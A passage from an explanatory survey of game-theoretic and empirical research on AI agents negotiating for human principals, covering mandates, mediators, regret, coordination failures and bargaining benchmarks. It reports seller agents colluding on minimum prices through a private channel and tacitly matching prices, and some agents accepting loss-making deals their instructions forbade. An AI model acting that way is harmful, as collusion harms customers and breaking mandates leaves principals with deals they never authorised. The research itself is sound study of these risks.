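3. The principals sell the right to any leftover money to an outsider in advance. It is worth $20 on average.
4. They split the proceeds equally. If the outsider pays the full $20, each principal's average rises from $10 to $20.

The proceeds don't depend on the agents' demands, so the agents should bargain as before. But the principals must not arrange in advance to make clashes more likely, the outsider must have no influence on the agents, and the sale price should stay hidden until the bargaining is over. The principals must also pay the outsider after a clash, even though they could do better by keeping the $40.

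Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random games of each size from 3×3 to 9×9 and found that payments between players made these improvements substantially more common and valuable. Payments also tended to make it harder to agree on a particular improvement, because they let one side take more of the gain.

Principals still have a reason to hide their reservation values. They can use a safe Pareto improvement without agreeing on what their agents would have done, but they need to know which outcomes would be better for both of them. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann identifies private information as an obstacle to a related proposal, in which an agent adopts a new goal so that others will threaten that goal instead of its original one. This is a serious limitation because bargainers usually have private information.

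### Mediated agent design

Another response is to change the choices that principals face when they select or configure an agent. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, argue that a mediator, such as the platform where the agents meet, should do this to make people better off overall.

In their example, two principals' agents bargain over a contract. Each principal chooses a strong or a cheap model, and the second can add a tool that looks up market prices. Strong models create more surplus but cost more. The tool makes the negotiation more efficient but also shifts bargaining power towards the second principal. With the payoffs they chose, the important outcomes are:

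| Choices | Principal 1 | Principal 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap models with the tool (the equilibrium) | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Strong models without the tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Cheap models without the tool (the equilibrium if the platform bans it) | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

Both principals would prefer strong models without the tool to the first outcome, but each does better with a cheap model whatever the other does. Banning the tool raises the total payoff, but the second principal loses 0.05 and would have reason to object. If payments are possible, the first principal could compensate the second and still keep most of her 0.72 gain.

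A mediator can also influence what principals choose by promising payments. Suppose two agents need a shared message format, and each principal chooses a format for her own agent. The principals earn 5 and 3 if both choose ordinary language, 3 and 5 if both choose a structured format, and −2 each if they choose differently. The mediator promises the first principal a bonus of 6 if she chooses ordinary language and the second doesn't. Ordinary language is then better for the first principal whatever the second chooses, so the second chooses it too, and the mediator never has to pay. The mediator could instead toss a coin and recommend the same format to both. Neither would gain by ignoring the recommendation if the other followed it, and each would earn 4 on average.

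Madmon and Tennenholtz also suggest that a platform could influence choices by deciding which information to reveal.

They acknowledge that intervention can discourage innovation, that some markets may correct themselves, and that mediation may make some people worse off. They suggest that a mediator could be required to make nobody worse off, though the ban in their example would fail that test without compensation.

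This approach relies on the mediator knowing the payoffs, or at least which choices are harmful. A platform that must ask the principals about their payoffs gives them another chance to lie, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's result still applies. A platform might also favour one side. In the format example, the bonus selects the outcome the first principal prefers.

### Verifiable mandates

Principals could also try to prove to each other what they have told their agents. Xie studies *mandates*, which are rules that software enforces, and shows that even identical fairness rules can prevent a trade.

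Suppose both principals agree that the buyer should keep 20% of what the bicycle is worth to him. The seller's agent estimates that it is worth $100 to the buyer and offers it for $80. The buyer's agent has different information and estimates $90, so it refuses to pay more than $72. The agents don't trade, although the seller would have accepted $60.

In general, let the seller's agent estimate the buyer's value at *m*_S and promise to leave him a share η. The buyer's agent estimates the value at *m*_B and insists on a share σ. They can trade only if

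(1 − η)*m*_S ≤ (1 − σ)*m*_B.

If the two shares are the same, the agents can't trade whenever the seller's estimate is higher, even by a dollar.

Whether evidence helps depends on what it proves. If the seller's agent can show a service record that raises the buyer's estimate to $100, the bicycle can sell for $80. Proof that the seller's agent applied its 20% rule would reassure a buyer who suspected overcharging, but it would not settle whether the bicycle is worth $90 or $100. And if the seller will leave the buyer only 10% of the value while the buyer requires 20%, their rules are incompatible even when they agree about the value.

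Verification can also lead both principals to give their agents less aggressive mandates. In one calculation, an item is worth either 1 or 3 to the buyer. The seller can let its agent charge whatever earns most at the time or restrict it to a lower price. The buyer can require either 5% or 25% of the item's estimated value. Without proof of the seller's rule, the only equilibrium is unrestricted pricing and a 25% requirement. Proof changes the only equilibrium to restricted pricing and a 5% requirement, and raises the seller's payoff from about 0.85 to 1.10 before the cost of verification. Xie chose these numbers to show that such a change is possible, and has no experimental data on how often it would happen.

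Verification can also hurt the buyer, because evidence that an item is valuable may persuade his agent to pay more for an item it would have bought anyway. Xie therefore finds that a seller may provide too little verification or too much.

I think the more basic problem is that a verified mandate proves what the principal instructed, not what she would have accepted. A seller who would accept less could tell her agent to refuse anything below $90 and then prove that she had. The proof would make her threat more credible, as Schelling's argument suggests. If the buyer also proved that he had set a $70 limit, the agents could not reach a deal. Verification helps most when it comes with a rule that both sides already consider reasonable.

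### Endorsing an instruction but not its result

The buyer in the earlier example values the bicycle at $80 but reports $61.67, and the seller would accept $60 but reports $65. Both agents follow their instructions, and the negotiation fails.

Given the other's rule, neither principal could have done better on average with a different instruction. Across the sellers he could have met in the example, the buyer would have earned an average of $15.13 with his false report and $11.34 with an honest one. The seller's averages are $1.13 with a false report and $0.84 with an honest one. Yet if both had told the truth, they would have traded at $70 and each gained $10.

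This makes informed approval harder to define. The buyer would probably regret his instruction if he learned what the seller had reported, because an honest report would have got him the bicycle for $72.50. But he couldn't have known that when he wrote the instruction. He might reasonably approve of his own decision, disapprove of the outcome and wish that both sides had used a different procedure. Asking whether he is satisfied with his agent would reveal little about which of these he meant.

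When a principal sets a limit as a bargaining tactic, what he authorised is also a weaker guide to what he would endorse. Here the buyer's limit rules out a purchase at $65 that would leave him $15 better off, so he might want his agent to ask before giving up. But if sellers knew that his agent always asked, stating a limit would no longer help him get a lower price. A principal who keeps the option to reconsider a limit therefore loses some of the benefit of a firm one.

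Researchers who study the agents' performance face the same problem. A researcher who sees only the written instructions would count this failed negotiation as a correct result, because the buyer's limit of $61.67 is below the seller's minimum of $65, so no deal appears possible.

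## Simulations of language models in repeated games

The learners in the theory adjust after every round. A language model's *weights*, the numbers that training sets, stay fixed while it negotiates. Suppose a seller's agent has just lost a sale by asking $90. It can do better next time in three ways:

- The prompt contains the record of earlier rounds, and the model responds to that record. The effect ends when the conversation does.
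- The software around the model saves a note, such as "buyers often refuse $90", and adds it to later prompts.
- The developer trains the model further, which changes the weights for everyone who uses the new version.

Most experiments test only how models respond to the record of earlier rounds in the prompt. A model that adapts well to one opponent over ten rounds retains none of what it learned for a sale to the next customer unless somebody saves notes or retrains it.

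### Regret

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, measured regret, which is how far a player falls short of the best fixed choice, for GPT-4, GPT-4o and some weaker models. In each round, the prompt listed the loss each option would have produced in every earlier round, and the model replied with a probability for each option. The researchers didn't tell the model to minimise regret or how to use the history.

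No finite experiment can prove that average regret shrinks to zero, so the study used two statistical tests. One checks whether average regret falls from round to round more often than it rises. The other estimates how fast total regret grows. If total regret after *t* rounds is proportional to *t*^β, with β below 1, average regret is falling.

The models passed in most settings, including those where losses changed at random, followed a trend or moved in cycles. They also did well in six standard types of two-player game and in 100 random games with three or four players, where each model saw only what its own actions would have earned. Their regret was often lower than that of standard no-regret algorithms. If the models kept performing this well, play would approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, which in the $40 game guarantees each principal only $10 a round.

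These tests are fairly easy to pass. Over 500 rounds of random costs, β was 0.85 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for a standard algorithm. At those rates, halving average regret would take about 100 times as many rounds for GPT-4o and about six times as many for the algorithm.

In the 500-round test, GPT-4o saw only each option's total past loss, to keep the prompt short. Park and colleagues also tested the effect of such a summary when the option with the higher loss alternated for a while and then stayed the same. GPT-4 did better than any fixed choice when it saw the full record, but much worse than the standard algorithms when it saw only the totals, presumably because alternating losses produce nearly equal totals. An agent that carries over short notes instead of full transcripts could miss patterns in the same way.

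GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo failed on two loss sequences designed to be hard. In one, the option with the lower loss alternated, with some noise added. In the other, after seeing the model's probabilities, the researchers assigned a loss of 10 to the option it favoured and 0 to the other. A model that always puts 90% on one option would lose an average of 9 a round. Because the two losses add up to 10 each round, always choosing the better of the two options would have lost at most 5 a round on average. Neither sequence came from a game, but an opponent who can predict an agent's next demand has much the same power over the agent's losses.

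The models' explanations of their choices tended to describe averaging past results and adding some randomness. Park and colleagues prove that training on human decisions could produce such behaviour, under strong assumptions about the data. This rule, *follow the perturbed leader*, adds random noise to each option's total past payoff and picks the option with the highest result. The rule is mean-based, so if bargaining agents follow it, a seller could exploit them by giving goods away first and raising the price later.

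The researchers also propose training models on regret directly:

1. Generate many random sequences of costs.
2. Let the model choose its way through each sequence, and calculate its regret.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce regret, giving the worst sequences the most influence.

This training method doesn't require anyone to label the right choices. For a very simple one-layer transformer (the type of network behind language models), the best weights provably implement a version of the follow-the-regularised-leader algorithm that is known to have no regret. Small transformers trained this way also handled the two sequences that GPT-4 had failed on, though GPT-4 had lower regret in random games.

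A buyer probably should not want this training for his agent, because it would teach the agent to concede to a seller who always demands $30.

### Failure to take turns

Low regret can also hide a failure to cooperate. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five models play ten-round games against each other and against simple programs. In one game, the Battle of the Sexes, two players each choose J or F. If both choose J, the first gets 10 points and the second 7. If both choose F, the points are reversed, and if they choose differently, neither gets anything. People often solve this problem by taking turns.

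When GPT-4 played against a program that alternated between options J and F, it chose its own favourite in every round, so the two matched only half the time. GPT-4 earned 50 points and the program earned 35. Each would have earned 85 if GPT-4 had followed the program's pattern.

Yet GPT-4 had no regret. Always choosing its favourite was the best fixed choice, since always choosing the other option would have earned 35. It had no swap regret either, because replacing its favourite with the other option throughout would have had the same result. Both measures compare GPT-4's choices only with simple replacements, none of which involves taking turns.

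When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the program's next move, it was right from round 5 onwards, but it still failed to take turns when playing. Changing the labels, the payoffs and the cover story did not fix this.

Asking GPT-4 to predict the other side's move before choosing its own fixed the problem. It then alternated from round 5 and matched the program in eight of ten rounds, which earned it 71 points. In a further test, 195 people each played against GPT-4, either with or without this prediction step. With the step, the two sides matched more often and people earned about 0.7 points more per round.

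The same experiments included the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. After the other player defected once, GPT-4 never cooperated again, even with a program that cooperated from then on. GPT-4 was more forgiving when told that the other player sometimes makes mistakes.

These models are now several generations old, and the coordination problem evidently depended on the model. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), a later test of the Battle of the Sexes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended up matching its partner almost perfectly, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated.

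The problem persists, though, and predicting first doesn't always solve it. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, ran Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, against itself for at least 200 rounds with its built-in reasoning switched off. In one game, two firms could cooperate by taking turns to run a promotion. The prompt described this pattern and told each agent to expect the other to follow it. In rounds 190 to 200, the agents never followed it, with or without the instruction to predict first.

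The agents followed the pattern every time with a more elaborate procedure, in which the model guessed the other side's strategy from a list and software then simulated how different responses would do over many future rounds. When the agents had to learn their own payoffs from noisy results, they followed the pattern about 76% of the time.

Kang also proves that agents which learn and plan in this way eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium. The theorem requires, among other conditions, that the agents treat the other side's true strategy as possible from the start, and it excludes some games without a pure equilibrium. In the experiments, even the plain model ended at an equilibrium in four of the five games. One of these was mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which a principal would have little reason to endorse, since each side earned 0 when both could have earned 3.

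### Identical agents in lockstep

In theory, two copies of the same program might keep making the same move at the same time. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reports very similar behavior in the open models Qwen and Granite. Without messages, 91.5% of Qwen agents and 83.2% of Granite agents switched actions after every round of a ten-round game.

One of the four games was Snowdrift, in which each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. In 583 of 600 Qwen pairs, both agents switched moves every round. In 88% of those pairs, they switched in sync, so both made the same move each round. Only the remaining 12% fell into useful turn-taking, with the two agents making opposite moves.

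This alternation looks like the cycle produced by best response. But nearly all pairs also alternated in Harmony, where best response never alternates because one action is better for each player whatever the other does. The models may simply have been continuing a pattern in the text, in which case the theory of learning describes their behavior without explaining it.

More capable models can also behave alike. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents that could communicate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma all chose the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

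Messages have inconsistent effects. They stabilised play for Qwen and Granite. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that they improved coordination in the Prisoner's Dilemma but tended to worsen it in the Battle of the Sexes.

### Differences between models

The largest follow-up to Akata and colleagues' work, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), used the same prompt structure to test 25 models on 38 games. Average coordination rates were similar across models, from 62% to 85%. These rates are hard to compare with GPT-4's 50% because they cover six games, including matching pennies, where one player is trying not to match.

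Cooperation varied far more. In games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. They also responded to the history very differently:

| Model | Cooperates after the other side cooperated | Cooperates after the other side defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
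| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

GPT-5 Nano barely adapts, and an opponent could teach Llama to cooperate more by defecting.

The models also differ in how they play the last round, when nobody can retaliate. All of them were told that the game had ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and never in round 10, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round 10. A principal whose agent cooperates in the last round might therefore lose out, for example on the final delivery of a supply contract. This is partly a guess, because Affonso tested the most capable models only against fixed strategies and only once per combination.

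Hiding the number of rounds from language models can keep them cooperating. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that didn't know when a Prisoner's Dilemma would end cooperated 89% to 95% of the time through round 15.

In Affonso's study, a model's willingness to cooperate in other games didn't predict how hard it bargained. When the models bargained with each other, they typically demanded between 32% and 51% of what was available. Claude models demanded 32% to 41% in the Nash demand game. If two agents bargaining over the bicycle each claimed 41% of the $40, they would always reach a deal but leave $7.20 unclaimed. At 32% each, they would leave $14.40. These agents would waste money by demanding too little, while the theory mostly deals with agents that demand too much.

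### Two transformers with conflicting goals

*Convergence Dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned Objectives* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and Earle, 2025) studies a much simpler case that can be solved exactly, because it is hard to tell what a full language model is doing when it adapts. Two one-layer transformers take turns editing the same list of numbers. Each has learned to move the numbers a small step towards a target implied by the examples in its own prompt, and the two targets differ.

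With a single number, the calculation is easy. Suppose the seller's agent is pulling a draft price towards $100 and the buyer's agent is pulling it towards $60. At each turn, the seller's agent closes 3% of the gap to its target and the buyer's agent closes 1%. The price stops making progress at about $90, where the two pulls cancel out. In general, if the strengths are *s*_S and *s*_B and the steps are small, the resting point is

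(100*s*_S + 60*s*_B)/(*s*_S + *s*_B).

In theory, neither agent reaches its target, but the one that pulls harder ends up closer to its own. When the targets consist of several numbers, each agent's error should be largest in the directions where the other agent pulls harder. In simulations with trained transformers, Cosentino and colleagues found that the errors matched these predictions and grew as the targets moved further apart.

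They describe this outcome as a bias that conflicting goals impose on both agents, but no outcome can fully satisfy two conflicting goals. For small steps, the resting point also minimises the sum of the two errors the agents are trying to reduce, so it is efficient by the agents' own measures. Whether it is fair depends on how hard each agent pulls. If the examples in its prompt made the buyer's agent pull only a third as hard as the seller's, the buyer would pay $90.

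The model is very different from a negotiation because its agents have no reservation values, can't refuse a deal or conceal anything, and each accept the other's last edit as a starting point. Cosentino and colleagues also tested GPT-5-mini, but they gave it the formula for each step and asked it to do the arithmetic, in a version where one side's data gave that side an advantage. The results fit the theory, which shows that GPT-5-mini can carry out the procedure, but not that it would bargain this way without those instructions. The researchers say their work doesn't directly explain how language models behave in open-ended tasks.

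### Training agents to bargain

A developer could train an agent by having copies of it bargain with each other and rewarding the behavior that earns the most. Whether this leads to fair splits or to deadlock can depend on how the agent behaves at the start.

Suppose copies of one agent play the $40 game, and training follows the replicator dynamic, which favours demands that earn more than average. If the agent starts by making all three demands equally often, a demand of $20 earns $13.33 on average and the other two earn $10. Training then leads both copies to demand $20. But if the agent starts by demanding $10 in 30% of rounds, $20 in 10% and $30 in 60%, the three demands earn $10, $8 and $9, so the fair demand of $20 dies out. The agent ends up at the mixed equilibrium between $10 and $30, where about 44% of negotiations fail.

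Agents can also improve through self-play without any change to their weights. In 2023, Fu and colleagues had language models haggle as buyer and seller while another model criticised their play. The researchers then added the negotiation record and the criticism to the next prompt. Park and colleagues cite this as evidence that models can improve each other at negotiation. The stronger models got better prices over repeated rounds but ran a higher risk of ending without a deal. A principal who saw only the prices of completed sales would not see that risk.

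General training can change an agent's behaviour even if nobody is trying to make it a better negotiator. In Affonso's tests, the cooperation rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over several generations of Google's Flash models. Affonso attributes these shifts to developers' training methods, though comparing finished models can't show which part of the training was responsible. A developer's larger models can also behave quite differently from its smaller ones. GPT-5.4, for example, cooperated 48.4% of the time.

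A firm that approved of how its agent treated suppliers last year may therefore find that the agent negotiates differently after a routine update, even with the same instructions. Rewording the instructions may also change how the agent negotiates, even without an update. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that extra information in the prompt can influence models' play in economic games relatively easily.

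### Sellers' agents that keep prices high

Agents sometimes converge on an outcome that every principal would endorse but that harms someone else. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell in the same market, each with a wholesale cost of 10 and instructions to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by round 3, and one pointed out that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without any direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Kang cites similar results by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) and others, and notes that they are sensitive to the wording of the prompt and to whether the agents can communicate. The sellers might object to an explicit agreement for fear of prosecution, but they would probably approve of the matched prices even if they knew how their agents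 had arrived at them. The customers pay more, and no agent represents them. All four tests of endorsement cover only the principals, so an outcome can pass every test and still be bad for customers.

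## Simulations of single negotiations against the best achievable deal

Repeated games show how agents adapt, but someone selling one bicycle needs to know what a single negotiation will produce. To measure that, researchers usually replace both principals with formulas that set what every possible deal is worth to each side. They put the relevant figures in the agents' prompts and let the agents negotiate. Because they know both sides' payoffs, they can check whether a deal leaves anyone worse off and calculate the best deal the agents could have reached.

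This is a very good test of acceptability and efficiency, but it can't test informed approval because the formula doesn't account for how the agent behaved. A $65 bicycle scores the same whether or not the buyer's agent invented a rival seller to get that price.

### A wholesale contract with hidden demand

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had agents bargain over a shop's order from a supplier. Each unit costs the supplier $30 to make and sells for $60 in the shop. The agents must agree on a quantity *q* and a total payment *T*, which give these profits:

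- buyer: 60 × (expected sales) − *T*
- seller: *T* − 30*q*

Only the buyer's agent knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The seller's agent considers both equally likely. If demand follows a bell curve with the study's standard deviation of 10, a buyer with high demand should order 80 units and can expect to sell about 76 of them, which gives a surplus of about $2,161. With low demand, the best order is 40 units and the surplus is about $961, so a buyer with high demand has a reason to pretend that demand is low.

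The agents alternate offers for up to ten rounds, and each round of delay shrinks each side's profit by that side's discount factor. The benchmark is a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, which extends subgame perfection to games with private information. In this equilibrium, each side does as well as it can given its beliefs, and updates those beliefs from the offers it sees. If the buyer's agent moves first, its opening offer reveals its demand and the two agree at once. If the seller's agent moves first, a high-demand buyer accepts the opening offer, while a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer, which the seller accepts. Equilibrium agreement takes 1.25 rounds on average.

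Liang and Xu tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations. In the main experiment, each model bargained with a copy of itself:

| Models | Agreement | Share of possible surplus | Rounds | Deals that lose money for one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 100.0% | 98.9% | 3.25 | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 99.9% | 96.4% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 96.8% | 91.0% | 2.75 | 19.2% |

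Most of the missing surplus came from poor contract terms. Failed negotiations accounted for about a quarter of it and loss-making deals for an eighth.

The loss-making deals matter more to a principal than that fraction suggests. The prompts told the agents to reject any deal with a negative profit, so these deals were neither acceptable nor authorised. Most came from two older models that don't reason before answering. GPT-4o-mini made them in 36.2% of negotiations and Qwen2.5-14B in 20.0%. The third baseline model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, can reason and made them in 2.9%.

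In 109 of 138 cases, the buyer's agent had overestimated revenue. For example, an agent might multiply 80 units by $60, expect $4,800 and agree to pay $4,700. Expected revenue is actually about $4,561, so the shop would lose about $139 on average. The contract would still be efficient, because 80 units is the right order and the supplier gains whatever the shop loses. A score based only on total surplus would not show the shop's loss.

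Delay seems to lose much more of the surplus than bad terms do. After discounting, the agents captured 66.2% of the possible surplus, compared with 96.4% in equilibrium. The flagship models did no better than the baseline ones because they bargained for longer. But a round between language models takes seconds, and few shops would notice the delay. Liang and Xu describe the discounted figures as a stress test. The loss would be more realistic if a person had to approve every offer.

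### Patience and the choice of model

The split of the surplus followed the discount factors, but less closely than theory predicts. With a discount factor of 0.4 for the buyer and 0.9 for the seller, the buyer's equilibrium share is about 13% of the surplus, but the buyers' agents got 40%. With the discount factors reversed, the equilibrium share is 91%, and they got 71%. All nine models reached splits closer to even than the equilibrium, which benefits the less patient principal at the expense of the more patient one.

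In Liang and Xu's analysis, four factors together explain only 15% of the variation in the split, and patience accounts for 90% of that explained variation. The model's provider, which isn't one of the four factors, also made a large difference. When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers averaged 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models.

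Self-play can't distinguish a tough buyer from a weak seller, however. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, got 91% as a buyer against a copy of itself but only 61% against Google's Gemini 3 Pro. When they swapped roles, Gemini got 79% as the buyer. Qwen3-Max had done so well against itself largely because it is a poor seller.

Between models from the same provider, the more capable one tended to get a better deal. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, the buyer got 35% of the surplus. With the roles reversed, GPT-5.2 got 52% as the buyer. But Qwen3-Max is also a flagship model, so general ability doesn't reliably predict how a model will do against another company's agent.

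A principal can also change the split by choosing which discount factor to put in the prompt, regardless of how much delay actually hurts her. For example, a shop that needs stock by Monday could tell its agent that it is in no hurry, which is another case of the meta-game. This is harder in practice than in the main experiment, where the prompts gave both agents both discount factors. A real supplier's agent would have to believe the shop's figure or infer it from the shop's offers. If both principals exaggerate their patience, the advantage may cancel out. Negotiations lasted longest, at 3.39 rounds, when both agents had a discount factor of 0.9.

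### Sealed bids with full information

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested ten models, including several of the most recent, and found that agents can do much worse when they know each other's limits. This is surprising because Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that private information makes some failures unavoidable, which suggests that sharing it would help.

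The clearest example is a *double auction* with three buyers and three sellers, each of whom wants to trade one unit. The six agents each submit one sealed price simultaneously. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on. A pair trades halfway between its two prices if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. In one condition, the agents knew how the buyers ranked by value and how the sellers ranked by cost. In another, they also knew everyone's exact values and costs. The table shows the share of the maximum possible gain that copies of the same model achieved.

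| Model | Rankings only | Exact figures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

In the bicycle example, a seller's agent that knows only its own limit of $60 might ask for $70, and a buyer's agent that knows only its own limit of $100 might bid $90. They trade at $80. If each agent learns the other's limit, the seller's agent may ask for $90 and the buyer's agent may bid $70. Neither can revise its price, so they don't trade and lose the whole $40 gain.

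With exact figures and one trader on each side, this auction closely resembles the Nash demand game, so the agents have no way to tell which of the many equilibrium prices to choose.

The experiment fits this explanation well. With exact figures, sellers' agents set asking prices further above their costs in all ten models, and buyers' agents bid further below their values in nine. For Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, the auction still paired the right traders, who would have achieved over 99% of the possible gains if every worthwhile pair had traded, but trades were lost because bids fell below asking prices.

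Exact figures did the most harm in markets where every worthwhile trade had a wide margin. In those markets, nine models completed fewer trades with exact figures, and the tenth completed the same number. In narrow-margin markets, several models completed more trades with exact figures, presumably because an agent that doesn't know how little room there is can easily ask for too much.

Using different models on the two sides didn't solve the problem. Erdogan and colleagues tested all six pairings of four models, and exact figures reduced the gains in every pairing by 5 to 15 percentage points.

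### Who makes the last offer

The collapse depends on the sealed bids. When one buyer and one seller could exchange six messages, exact figures improved the results for seven of the ten models. Erdogan and colleagues scored these negotiations with the Nash product, which multiplies the buyer's gain by the seller's, scaled so that an even split scores 1 and no deal scores 0. Selling the bicycle for $90 scores 0.75, and selling it for $99 scores about 0.1.

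A negotiation with only two messages is the ultimatum game. When GPT-5.1 agents knew both sides' limits, sellers who made the offer got 97.3% of the surplus on average, and sellers who received it got 0.4%. These shares almost exactly matched what subgame perfection predicts, whereas people's behaviour in Roth and Erev's experiments did not. When the agents knew only that a worthwhile deal existed, the shares were 68.8% and 27.4%.

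In theory, allowing six messages shouldn't matter, because the agent that starts also makes the last offer, in the fifth message, and the other can then only accept or reject it. Yet most models split the surplus much more evenly than theory predicts. GPT-5.1 did so less than most. When it had exact figures, 57% of its negotiations reached that last offer, compared with 17% when it knew only that a deal was possible. In about three-quarters of these last offers, it demanded more than it had in its previous proposal.

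Grok 4.7 had the most extreme results. Exact figures raised its agreement rate from 80% to 100%, but the average score of its deals fell from 0.89 to 0.17. Sellers got 98.7% of the surplus when they started and 17.4% when they didn't.

The low score needs careful interpretation because the agents were told to maximise their own gains. A seller whose agent gets 98.7% has little reason to object. The buyer also gets an acceptable and efficient deal, but he might well object if he learned that he paid almost his maximum because the other agent spoke first.

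Order can matter in a different way when a customer has many sellers to choose from. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal et al., 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents deal with competing businesses' agents. Every model tested favoured the first proposal it received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. The agents came close to the best possible outcome only with ideal search results. A customer who saw only the final purchase would not know that a better offer had arrived a moment later.

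### Swaps without money

More information has mixed effects when agents trade several goods. Suppose agent A has two units of X and agent B has two units of Y. A values each unit of X at $1 and each unit of Y at $3, while B values X at $3 and Y at $1. If they swap everything, each gains $4. But if A insists on two units of Y for one of X, A gains $5 and B gains $1, which B may accept because it is better than no deal.

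The second deal is efficient in the sense used so far, because no other swap would make B better off without hurting A. But it loses a quarter of the total gain. If B could pay cash, both would prefer to swap everything and have B pay A $2. Studies that score total gains therefore apply a stricter test than efficiency when the agents can't use money.

In an example reproduced by Erdogan and colleagues, two Claude Sonnet 5 agents swapped two units for two when they knew only each other's rankings, and two for one when they knew the exact values. This example is unrepresentative. Across 90 two-good markets, knowing the exact values helped Claude Sonnet 5 agents find better trades, which raised their total gains from 72.1% to 85.6% of the maximum.

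GPT-6 Sol had less room to improve because it already achieved 97.7% with rankings, and exact values reduced this to 90.8%. In markets that gave B more opportunity to take a larger share at the expense of the total, counteroffers of this kind rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. B's gain rose by 11.1% of the maximum total and A's fell by 22.5%.

Finding a good trade is much harder with ten goods. In that setting, exact values improved the result for nine of the ten models and barely changed it for GPT-6 Sol. They also worked very well when a mediator used them to propose the trade with the largest total gain, which either agent could reject. But that mediator had the true values, which real principals might misreport.

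### People, language models and a purpose-built trader

A computed optimum also lets researchers compare agents with people. For *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) paid 216 people to trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player had private values between 10 cents and $1 for the other colours. Players took turns proposing swaps, and each game ended after nine proposals.

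The researchers then replayed the games from the same starting positions with groups of language models and with groups of *Bayesian agents*, programs written specifically for this game. A Bayesian agent works as follows:

1. It starts with the known range of values that the other players might have.
2. It proposes the swap with the highest expected gain, which is the gain if somebody accepts multiplied by the probability that somebody will.
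3. After each response, it rules out any values that don't fit what the other players did.

If such an agent values blue chips at 90 cents and wants to buy some with green ones, its best opening offer is nine green chips for ten blue, or 45 cents per blue chip. It would gain $4.50 if either of the others accepted, but there is a 37% chance that both would refuse. A more generous offer would be refused less often but would earn less on average.

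The Bayesian agents' offers were often refused, but their groups captured 74% to 80% of the possible gains, more than any other groups. In the three-colour version, people captured 59% and OpenAI's GPT-4o captured 62%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse.

People and GPT-4o reached these results in different ways. People tended to propose fair-looking trades, which others often refused. GPT-4o made cautious offers that left more for the other side, and other copies of it usually accepted. Generosity reduces average earnings only slightly when everyone else is equally generous. Qian and colleagues never mixed the groups, so the 62% doesn't measure what GPT-4o would earn against a Bayesian agent, where its generosity would probably reduce its earnings substantially. Both language models also date from 2024.

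### Results that vary between studies

The most consistent result for recent models is that they almost always reach a deal, but this is also one of the least useful results. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), where 18 models each ran a simulated online business, every model reached a deal in at least 96% of the negotiations it concluded with honest suppliers. This excludes the 10.9% of negotiations that the models started and then abandoned. Prices varied much more. Claude Opus 4.7 kept 81% of the available bargaining range on average, while Kimi K2.6 kept 60%.

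It is less clear whether more capable models negotiate better. Liang and Xu found that better models create more value, but *LLM Rationalis?*, which compared four models with people, found no improvement with better models. Its models opened at extreme positions regardless of their leverage. The two results may be compatible, since a better model can find a more valuable contract without haggling better over price.

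In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) found large differences even among leading models. They used a job negotiation from a business-school course, in which the two sides can gain by trading concessions on different terms. Pairs of trained students achieved 87% of the maximum joint gain on average. Pairs of GPT-5 agents achieved 96%, and pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents only 80%. Adding software that tracked the other side's preferences and planned each round raised Claude's result to 90% but barely changed GPT-5's. The study excluded models that did not reliably walk away when no worthwhile deal existed, so its results are weak evidence about agents that haven't passed that test.

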